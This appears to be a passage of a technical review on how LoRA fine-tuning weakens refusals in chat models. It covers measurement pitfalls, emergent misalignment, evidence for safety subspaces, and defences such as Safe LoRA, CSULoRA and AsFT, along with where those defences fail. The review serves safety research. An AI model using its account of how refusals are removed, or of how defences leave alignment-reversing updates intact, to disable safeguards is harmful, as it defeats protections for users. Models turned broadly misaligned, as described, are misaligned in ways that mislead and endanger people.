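Other recent papers disagree about how reliable the effect is. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning raised average rates of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instructions and common-sense questions. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of safety from harmless data was inconsistent across datasets and training settings, so they studied data that was 5% unsafe. Rank-16 LoRA fine-tuning on this data raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 60.6% for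 Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.5% to 48.9% for Gemma-3-4B. Both teams propose remedies, so they had a reason to choose settings in which ordinary LoRA does visible damage.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from several benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. For each model and dataset, the table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful for the version that was most accurate on the training task.

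| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The harmful share rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but in eight of those it rose by less than three percentage points. Qwen3-4B became much safer after training on three of the four datasets, perhaps because it had more room to improve. These are all small open models, and the results may not hold for the much larger ones that companies deploy.

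### When a safety score measures incoherence

The two most alarming numbers in the table, 48.7% and 35.8%, are probably misleading. The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and after training on ARC the Qwen models often gave similar answers to the safety questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined one Qwen3-4B model that did this and found that Llama Guard had labelled many of its meaningless answers unsafe.

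A model that answers "C" to every harmful question is useless but harmless, and its safety score depends almost entirely on how its answers are judged. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues detect refusals by searching for common refusal phrases, so their method would count every "C" as a successful attack. GPT-4, using Qi and colleagues' scale, would probably give none of these answers a 5, because a 5 requires the model to fulfil the request.

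The second kind of error makes a damaged model look safe. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on Alpaca for five passes instead of one, its harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 23.0%. They suspect that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests, so the lower rate may not mean that its refusals had recovered. Even one pass had lowered its score on MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability marked out of 10, from 8.00 to 6.68.

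Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model performs its intended task, and only then measure safety. Otherwise a study can report the safety of a model that nobody would use. They also recommend checking for incoherent output by measuring the perplexity of the answers to the safety questions, for which they used GPT-2.

They found that harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the task usually kept improving. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as they had been at the start, and only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average. They don't know why safety recovers. A study that stops after one pass, as Qi and colleagues' main benign runs did, could therefore find a larger loss of safety than a developer would see after training to the best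 accuracy.

The choice of test questions can reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on one benchmark and more harmful on another. Models trained on Alpaca complied with more requests than the number of answers Llama Guard classified as harmful, which suggests that some of their answers were safe without being refusals. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes through the training data, while compliance rose overall.

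Detecting refusals by keyword can misclassify harmless answers as harmful. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one that rejected the link. The keyword method counted this as harmful because it contained no refusal, while GPT-4 gave it a score of 1, the lowest for harmfulness. After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned for one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the keyword method flagged 44.6% of its answers, while GPT-4 gave 31.8% the highest harmfulness score. Percentages from studies with different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

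### Whether low rank itself matters

A low rank might protect refusals, because the adapter can change each weight matrix's output in only a few directions. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that LoRA models stayed closer to the original model than a fully fine-tuned model did, and behaved more like the fully fine-tuned model as the rank rose. Staying close was a drawback in that study, because the LoRA models kept some of the original's toxicity, but it could help a chat model keep refusing harmful requests. However, if refusals depend on only a few directions in the model, even a very low rank could be enough to disable them.

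Qi and colleagues found a harmfulness rate of 25.2% after training on Alpaca with LoRA, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning. The two runs used different batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and learning rates, so the higher rate may not be due to LoRA. The table adds results from the same paper for full fine-tuning with other settings.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Harmfulness rate |
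|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2×10⁻⁵ | 128 | 16.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2×10⁻⁵ | 16 | 23.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5×10⁻⁵ | 128 | 34.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5×10⁻⁵ | 16 | 46.4% |
| LoRA | 1×10⁻⁴ | 16 | 25.2% |

At a batch size of 16 and the lower learning rate, full fine-tuning comes within 1.6 percentage points of LoRA, or about five answers out of 330. The two methods still use different learning rates, but using the same rate would also be unfair because LoRA usually needs a much higher one. LoRA looks worse, about the same or much better depending on which full fine-tuning row one compares it with.

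Raising the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at all four batch sizes that Qi and colleagues tried. Smaller batches generally increased harmfulness too, but they also meant more training steps, since one pass with a batch size of 16 has eight times as many updates as one with a batch size of 128. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, also found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5×10⁻⁵. They suggest a lower rate as a simple precaution.

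*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for training a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each. At the original learning rates, LoRA's accuracy was about two percentage points lower. At rates chosen on separate validation data, it was 0.4 points higher, and the two methods were statistically equivalent. The experiment did not measure refusals, but a fair comparison of refusals would also need learning rates chosen this way.

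Most direct evidence on rank comes from other kinds of model or other kinds of harm. *SPQR* (2025) fine-tuned image generators on harmless pictures and captions, and found that LoRA often preserved safety at least as well as full fine-tuning. Among ranks 4, 8 and 16, higher ranks lost more safety. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that low-rank adapters lost more accuracy when training data had been corrupted to make the model perform badly, but high-rank adapters were more vulnerable to backdoors, hidden triggers planted through the training data that change a model's behaviour.

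Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested adapters of rank 16 and 64 on chat models, applying them either to the query and value matrices or to every linear layer. But their main safety results either average over these four settings or come from the most accurate one, so they don't isolate the effect of rank or of which layers were adapted.

Fine-tuning with adapters can also add refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with much less loss of reasoning ability. If a low-rank change is enough to add refusals, another could presumably remove them.

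There is little evidence on how adapter rank affects refusals. No published experiment seems to vary only the rank of a current chat model's adapters, tune the learning rate at each rank and measure refusals. The evidence on learning rate is better, so a developer who wants to preserve refusals should probably lower the learning rate before considering the rank.

### Narrow training and wider misalignment

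Fine-tuning can also cause harm that a test of refusals would miss. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to give harmful answers to ordinary questions on other topics. In one case, a model trained only on insecure code could endorse extremist politics and misogyny.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied where this behaviour spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 training sets, each containing 4,100 prompts with harmful answers. They used LoRA to train open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on one set at a time, then tested them on all 12 combinations and a broader set of prompts.

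A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes meaningless answers, which avoids the problem with the ARC models.

Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to between 81% and 86%, depending on which of four datasets it was trained on. Misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between tasks. Training on bad medical advice, for example, would tend to affect financial advice more than medical summaries. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do. Open-ended prompts were also more vulnerable than prompts that left little room for a coherent but harmful answer.

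A developer who fine-tunes a model to give advice in one field should therefore also test its advice in other fields. Further training on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, even when both differed from those that had caused it.

Askin and colleagues then used the misaligned models as teachers for models that were still aligned. They had the teachers answer ordinary prompts, filtered out the misaligned answers and trained the students on the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B, the students gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time on average, compared with 83.3% for their teachers. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rate was 25.6%. In another version, the students wrote the answers themselves and the teachers only supplied the probabilities of the words the students had chosen. The rate on ordinary prompts was 67.2%,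 so checking the training text for harmful content is not enough if the teacher is misaligned.

Because these experiments used LoRA, they don't show whether full fine-tuning would spread misalignment more or less. A high rank is not necessary, since earlier work cited in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* examines whether the effect is robust, using both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-14B. But its rank-1 set-up also has four times the α, twice the learning rate, and a single adapter instead of adapters on all the target matrices, so any difference between the two set-ups could come from those settings instead of the rank.

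## Where refusal behaviour sits in the weights: work from 2024

Low-rank changes to a chat model's weights can clearly affect its refusals. There is much weaker evidence for a safety subspace, a small set of directions that affects safety behaviour but hardly affects general ability. Many proposals for protecting refusals assume that such a subspace exists. If it does, developers could keep fine-tuning away from those directions and leave them intact during compression.

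### Directions in weights and in activations

A direction can belong to the activations or to the weights. A direction in the weights is an input or output direction of a matrix, or of a change to that matrix.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely determines whether the model refuses. Refusal may still depend on many directions in the weights, because many layers can add to the same activation direction, and the components that recognise a request for malware may differ from those that recognise fraud.

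A single direction is probably too simple a description of refusal, even in the activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and the directions differed. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model cannot do. Yet adding any of these directions to the activations had much the same effect, which suggests a shared core with some variation.

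*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further complications from 2025. One team found families of directions that could control refusal, and another found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A model can therefore recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, so "safety" may not be a single thing to locate.

### Refusal components in Llama-2

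Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested the hypothesis on two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. They looked for rank-1 components that mattered to refusals but not to ordinary instructions. In the smaller model, these were fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 components, or about 2.5%. Refusals depended on these components, but general ability barely did. A similar search among individual weights identified about 3% of the weights.

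Whether general ability "barely" fell depends on the threshold. The smaller model averaged 58% on six general tests, and Wei and colleagues treated anything above 50% as reasonable. Guessing would average about 37.5%, so a drop to 50% would erase roughly two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. Some of their results showed no loss.

The components that mattered most to refusals were also needed for general ability. Removing the single most important one from each matrix reduced average accuracy to 38%, about the score expected from guessing. This is unsurprising, since a model has to understand a request before it can decline it, and has to write grammatically to do so. The study therefore supports a limited version of the hypothesis, in which some of the components used for refusing are separate from general ability and the rest are shared. The overlap was smaller in the MLP than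 in attention.

Wei and colleagues also removed the components *least* important to refusals. This slightly improved the model's resistance to attacks that manipulate how it selects its next word. Results were erratic for attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the prompt, possibly because the researchers had optimised those strings for the original model.

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights that appear to carry refusals would preserve refusals during fine-tuning. They froze individual weights, because rank-1 components are harder to freeze, and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Freezing two-thirds of the weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23% after ten examples, but only from 94% to 89% after 100. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which can overstate harm, but the small improvement after 100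 examples is still discouraging. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

### Whether different data identify the same weights

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that a real safety region should have three properties. Changing it should change the model's safety, the change should leave the model's other abilities intact, and researchers should find the same region whichever harmful requests they use to look for it. Earlier work had mostly checked the first two.

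They tested the third property with four published methods, including the two that Wei and colleagues had used for individual weights. They ran each method on ten datasets to get ten regions, then divided the number of weights in all ten by the number in at least one. This ratio is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no weight appears in all of them.

Most of the ratios were between 0.28 and 0.72. When the researchers removed everything that also mattered to ordinary instructions, the ratios fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 for the methods that select weights or whole rows and columns, and below 0.1 for a method for identifying safety-critical weights in LoRA adapters. They could not reproduce the main result of the fourth method, which is meant to identify safety-critical layers.

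The ratio is strict because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten regions. If each region contained 100 weights, with 60 common to all ten and 40 unique to that region, the ratio would be 60/460, or 0.13, even though any two regions would share 60% of their weights. Random regions of this kind would have almost nothing in common, so the results are compatible with a substantial shared core. But the hypothesis is about the part of the model used only for safety, and that part was the least stable.

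Li and colleagues did not test rank-1 components, so their work leaves open whether the 2.5% found in Llama-2 would change with other data. They also cite two 2025 studies in which freezing the supposed safety region preserved refusals during fine-tuning, contrary to Wei and colleagues' result. Nobody seems to have explained the disagreement.

### Adding refusals with LoRA

Another way to test the hypothesis is to train refusals into a model and see what else changes. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained chat models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe answers. They compared LoRA, full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples mixed in. The table gives, in per cent, the attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks and the accuracy on MMLU's exam questions and on mathematics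 problems.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | MMLU | Maths | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

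LoRA made both models much safer with almost no drop in their other scores. On a third model, Mistral-7B, it lowered the MMLU score by about three points. Llama's score of 9.3% after full fine-tuning is well below the 25% that guessing would give. Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless requests, so Llama had probably started refusing exam questions rather than forgotten the answers.

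They explain LoRA's advantage by comparing the change ΔW with the original matrix W₀. They take the SVD of each and keep the eight strongest input directions, which form the columns of V_Δ and V₀. The similarity is the largest entry of an 8×8 matrix:

$$\mathrm{similarity} = \max_{i,j}\,\left(V_{\Delta}^{\top}V_0\right)_{ij}$$

Each entry is the cosine of the angle between an input direction of the change and an input direction of the original matrix. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular and have a cosine of 0. Mou and colleagues computed the similarity for every attention and MLP matrix and reported the five highest values for each model. These were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

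The reasoning behind the measure is that a change affects an input x only through its own input directions:

$$\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)$$

If x lies entirely in the original matrix's main directions and every $v_i$ is perpendicular to them, the change has no effect on x.

A similarity below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of the thousands of cosines compared across a model would be around 0.06. The result therefore shows that LoRA's changes mostly lie outside the original matrices' strongest directions, as random changes would, but not that any of the weaker directions are specific to safety. Hu and colleagues had already found that a GPT-3 adapter unrelated to safety used directions that were weak in the original matrix.

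Real text also doesn't necessarily use a matrix's strongest input directions, which is why SVD compression needs whitening. Measuring how far the activations move is a more direct test, and Mou and colleagues did this with 400 harmless instructions and jailbreaks. LoRA moved the activations less than full fine-tuning on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. This is better evidence that LoRA's changes act selectively.

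The best evidence that safety differs from other tasks comes from a comparison of three adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on safety data, one on finance and one on code. The safety adapter had the lowest similarity to the original weights and did the least damage to general ability. The comparison covers only one model, and the difference may arise because teaching a model to refuse requires less new knowledge than teaching it finance.

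The measure also depends on how many directions it includes. When Mou and colleagues included more directions than the adapter's rank, the similarity rose substantially. The extra directions have singular values of practically zero and contribute nothing to the change, so their similarity is meaningless.

### How small a safety update can be

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* found that a rank-1 LoRA was enough to teach refusals to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and that it balanced safety and reasoning as well, or nearly as well, as higher ranks did. Adapting only the up-projections in 16 of the 48 layers worked almost as well as adapting them in every layer, provided the 16 were in the middle of the model.

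Full fine-tuning on the same data produced changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most of the matrices. The eight strongest directions of such a change can account for at most 20% of its squared Frobenius norm. Mou and colleagues' measure may therefore miss most of what full fine-tuning does, although they tested different models.

The paper also gives a theory of why low rank protects other abilities, using a simplified linear model. If the new task needs rank r* and the adapter has a higher rank r, the share of the original ability lost is at most about

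$$\frac{r-r^*}{s}$$

where s is the stable rank of the matrix that represents the original ability. If refusals need rank 1 and the adapter has rank 8, the bound is 7% for s = 100 but 70% for s = 10. On this account, LoRA works well here because refusing is a simple task and reasoning is a complex one.

But the theory assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular input directions, which is much of what the safety-subspace hypothesis claims. Its predictions also have mixed support. LoRA gave a poor balance between safety and ability on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which the paper attributes to instruction-following being a simpler ability than reasoning. Mou and colleagues had good results with larger models of the same kind, so the model's small size or the choice of tests could be responsible instead.

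A rank-1 change that teaches a model to refuse does not necessarily show where the model's existing refusals are stored, because many different small changes might have the same effect. Similarly, many random subspaces of a network's weight space contain a good solution.

### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety behaviour has a distinct linear subspace, as defences such as Safe LoRA assume. These defences derive the subspace from the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's. The researchers took the SVD of this difference in five Llama and Qwen models and used its output directions as candidate safety directions.

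In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay in some of the candidate directions. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B when they kept half of the directions. GPT-4o-mini scored harm from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the table shows the average score.

| Part of the change kept | Maths accuracy | Harm score |
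|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 47% | 1.55 |
| Half, from a random matrix | 52% | 1.68 |
| Half, chosen at random from the candidates | 53% | 1.63 |
| Half, the strongest candidates | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

Keeping the strongest candidate directions preserved more of the model's mathematical accuracy and more of its harmful behaviour. Removing them instead reduced both, and accuracy fell faster than when the researchers removed random directions. The candidates appear to be directions in which any change has a large effect, so blocking them would protect refusals mainly by making fine-tuning less effective.

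This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that the components most important to refusals also support general ability. It doesn't rule out the smaller set that Wei and colleagues isolated, because Ponkshe and colleagues did not first subtract what the candidates share with general ability.

A second experiment looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights by comparing whole changes with each other. For each change, the researchers kept enough output directions to reach a chosen share of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the k₁ and k₂ directions kept from two changes, their overlap is

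$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

The overlap is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For random sets of k₁ and k₂ directions in d dimensions, the expected overlap is max(k₁, k₂)/d.

The largest overlap was between training on harmful answers and training on mathematics. If safety had its own subspace, training on harmful answers should have overlapped most with the original safety training, since both would act on that subspace in opposite ways. When the researchers replaced the chat models with base models that they had trained only on safe answers, the safety training also overlapped most with mathematics. All the overlaps were above chance, so the changes share directions, but those directions are not specific to safety.

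These results are compatible with the low similarities that Mou and colleagues found. Mou and colleagues compared the input directions of a safety update with those of the original weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared the output directions of different updates with each other. A safety update can avoid the strongest directions of the original weights and still use the same directions as an update for mathematics.

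In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the resulting activation vectors. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems. They take this as evidence against a distinct safety subspace in the activations too.

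That conclusion is too broad, because this kind of overlap can miss a single refusal direction. Suppose harmless prompts give the activations (−1, 10) and (−1, −10), while harmful ones give (1, 10) and (1, −10). In both sets, the second entry accounts for 99% of the squared size, so the overlap is 1 at any threshold up to 99%. Yet the sign of the first entry separates the two sets perfectly. The refusal-direction finding requires only such a difference, and harmful prompts can otherwise use the same directions as harmless ones.

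### A pruning test in a vision-language model

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether components that seem critical in the activations are also critical when the weights are damaged. They used LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images, and a benchmark of 420 harmful inputs with matching harmless ones. The 81 components they studied were whole attention blocks, whole MLPs and the projector that passes image information to the language model.

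They ranked the components by how strongly each one's activations affected refusal, then pruned half of the weights in the top 30. The table gives the share of harmful inputs that the model coherently refused and the share of answers that were incoherent.

| Components pruned | Refused | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| 30 supposedly critical | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 chosen at random (average of ten trials) | 32.6% | 2.2% |
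| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% |

Pruning the supposedly critical components reduced refusals no more than pruning random ones. Pruning only the top-ranked component, the projector, lowered refusals by just about three points. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a pathway that is spread across the middle layers and can still work when some of its parts are damaged.

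This is good evidence against using activation rankings to decide which layers to spare from pruning. It is weaker evidence about whether a safety subspace exists, because a few directions inside an attention block could matter a lot even if the block as a whole does not. The pruning method is also designed to keep the weights that most affect each layer's output, so it may have left such directions largely intact. A random choice of 30 components from 81 would include about 11 of the critical ones on average, which makes a difference harder to detect. The model also refused only 39% of harmful inputs before pruning, which makes it poorly suited to finding strong refusal mechanisms.

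## Fine-tuning methods that protect refusals, from 2024

Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve a chat model's refusals when a developer fine-tunes it with LoRA. Some methods correct the adapter after training, and others restrict what it can learn during training. Most try to estimate which directions matter for safety, although the evidence for a separate safety subspace is weak. The papers introducing these methods report large gains, but results from other teams are more mixed.

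### Safe LoRA: correcting a trained adapter

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the difference between a chat model and its base model as a guide to safety. For each matrix with an adapter, their method computes

$$V = W_{\mathrm{aligned}} - W_{\mathrm{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}$$

It then measures the cosine similarity between the adapter's update ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW.

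For example, suppose a layer has these weights:

$$W_{\mathrm{aligned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\mathrm{unaligned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad V = C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Chat training changed only the first output here. Now suppose fine-tuning mostly changes the second:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\,\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

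The similarity is 0.24, so with a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA replaces the update. The adapter's effect on the input (1, 1) then falls from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.2, 0). If the two rows of ΔW were swapped, the similarity would be 0.97 and Safe LoRA would keep the whole update.

Safe LoRA can keep an unsafe update because its rule treats changes in the directions that chat training used as safe. In this example, the update −V has a similarity of exactly 1, so Safe LoRA would keep it, even though it would turn the aligned weights back into the unaligned ones.

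C is also not a true projection. It multiplies the part of the update along V's i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, and these factors average ‖V‖/n over n output directions. Even if ‖V‖ were 61.95, the norm Hu and colleagues measured for a whole GPT-3 query matrix, the average factor for a 4096×4096 matrix would be 1.5%. The replacement therefore probably erases most of an update, except along V's strongest directions.

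The paper's exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, has a different problem. When V is square, the inverse exists only if V is invertible, and the projection is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues report good results with this version too, so their code presumably computed an approximate inverse.

The Safe LoRA paper tests its method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. The attack success rate is the share of answers to Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions that contain no refusal phrase. The task score for the chat summaries is word overlap with a human summary. For the other two datasets, it is the MT-Bench score out of 10.

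| Training data | Attacks: LoRA | Attacks: Safe LoRA | Task: LoRA | Task: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Chat summaries + 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Chat summaries only | 9.7% | 3.9% | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The original model had an attack success rate of 3.0%, an MT-Bench score of 6.31 and a summary score of 34. In the first row, where Safe LoRA replaced every update, the corrected model is almost indistinguishable from the original, as one would expect if the correction had erased the adapter. The summary results are better evidence, because the model kept nearly all of what it had learned and Safe LoRA replaced only about 11% of the updates.

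The results were weaker on other models. When the summarisation data included harmful examples, Safe LoRA reduced Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 20.6% to 10.3%. It reduced Gemma's from 93.3% to 32.4%, but Gemma's summary score also fell, from 50.0 to 46.5.

Safe LoRA needs little computation. It requires no further training, and computing C took 0.0086 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. Choosing how many updates to replace is harder. When harmful examples made up 10%, 30% and 50% of the training data, Hsu and colleagues replaced 7, 18 and 34 updates respectively. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is harmful could not choose these numbers in advance.

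### CSULoRA and SafeDelta: smaller corrections

CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, shrinks the suspect parts of an update instead of removing them. It also starts from V, but considers input directions as well as output directions. On each side, it keeps enough of V's strongest directions to hold 95% of its squared size. Two projections, P_L for outputs and P_R for inputs, then split the update into four blocks:

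$$\Delta W = P_L\Delta W P_R + P_L\Delta W\bar P_R + \bar P_L\Delta W P_R + \bar P_L\Delta W\bar P_R, \qquad \bar P = I - P$$

CSULoRA leaves the first block unchanged. For the other three, it looks for a new update that stays close to the old one but has less weight in those blocks. This minimisation has an exact solution, which multiplies each block b by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_1 + 0.05\,E_{\mathrm{total}}}$$

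where E is a block's squared size and E₁ belongs to the first block. A block that is large compared with the first one shrinks the most, but the constant 0.05 ensures that no block shrinks by more than a factor of 21.

In the 2×2 example, each block is a single entry. Their squared sizes are 0.01 and 0.01 in the top row and 0.16 and 0.16 in the bottom row, so the update becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.073 \\ 0.058 & 0.058 \end{pmatrix}$$

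The new matrix has rank 2, while the old one had rank 1, so CSULoRA finishes by truncating the new matrix to the adapter's original rank. Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA would leave the update −V almost unchanged.

SafeDelta, a 2025 method, works on the whole change in weights rather than on LoRA's two factors. According to Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, it estimates how much the change has degraded safety, then applies a correction meant to limit that loss while preserving usefulness. They did not include it in their experiments.

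Several other methods were rerun. Each model was trained on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and the average score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. RESTA adds a "safety vector" back to the fine-tuned weights.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attacks | IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: attacks | IFEval |
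|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 2.7% | 73.6 | 2.5% | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0 | 48.9% | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9 | 4.0% | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6 | 54.6% | 85.0 |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5 | 6.5% | 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2 | 1.4% | 85.8 |

CSULoRA is the only method that restores refusals on both models while keeping a real improvement on the task. On Llama, it loses 40% of LoRA's gain in IFEval. Its attack success rates are lower than those of the original models, but by only five or six requests out of 520, in a single training run.

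Safe LoRA's failure on Llama may be partly due to its settings. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default threshold of 0.5 for both models, whereas the original Safe LoRA paper adjusted the number of replacements to each case. CSULoRA has no threshold to tune, although its values of 95% and 0.05 are also choices. The correction requires no retraining, but it needs the base model's weights and several matrix decompositions.

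### AsFT: penalising updates during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use the same difference V during training. They add a penalty on the part of the update that lies outside it:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C_V)\,\Delta W\|^2, \qquad C_V = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

Their motivation was an experiment that moved a model's weights in different directions and measured its safety. The model stayed safe under much larger moves along V than along directions taken from harmful fine-tuning, a pattern they call a "narrow safety basin". In Llama-2-7B, the cosine between V and the harmful updates averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Harmful fine-tuning therefore does not simply reverse chat training, so the −V problem is less of a worry in practice.

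But in a space with billions of dimensions, a great many updates are nearly perpendicular to V, including harmless ones. If V is treated as a single direction, as in the cosine, almost all of a typical update lies outside it, so the penalty would be almost the same as a penalty on the update's size. If V is treated as a matrix, the penalty is zero whenever V is square and invertible, which is the same flaw as in Safe LoRA's exact projection.

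The main comparison doesn't include a simple penalty on the update's size, which would show whether V contributes anything. Lisa, one of the baselines, also limits how far the weights move. Its average harmful score was 14.5% when it started from the chat model, compared with 21.5% for LoRA and 4.1% for AsFT.

These averages come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned for ten passes on 1,000 examples of AGNEWS, which involves sorting news stories by topic. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judged unsafe. The table gives this score for different proportions of harmful training data, along with the average accuracy on the news task.

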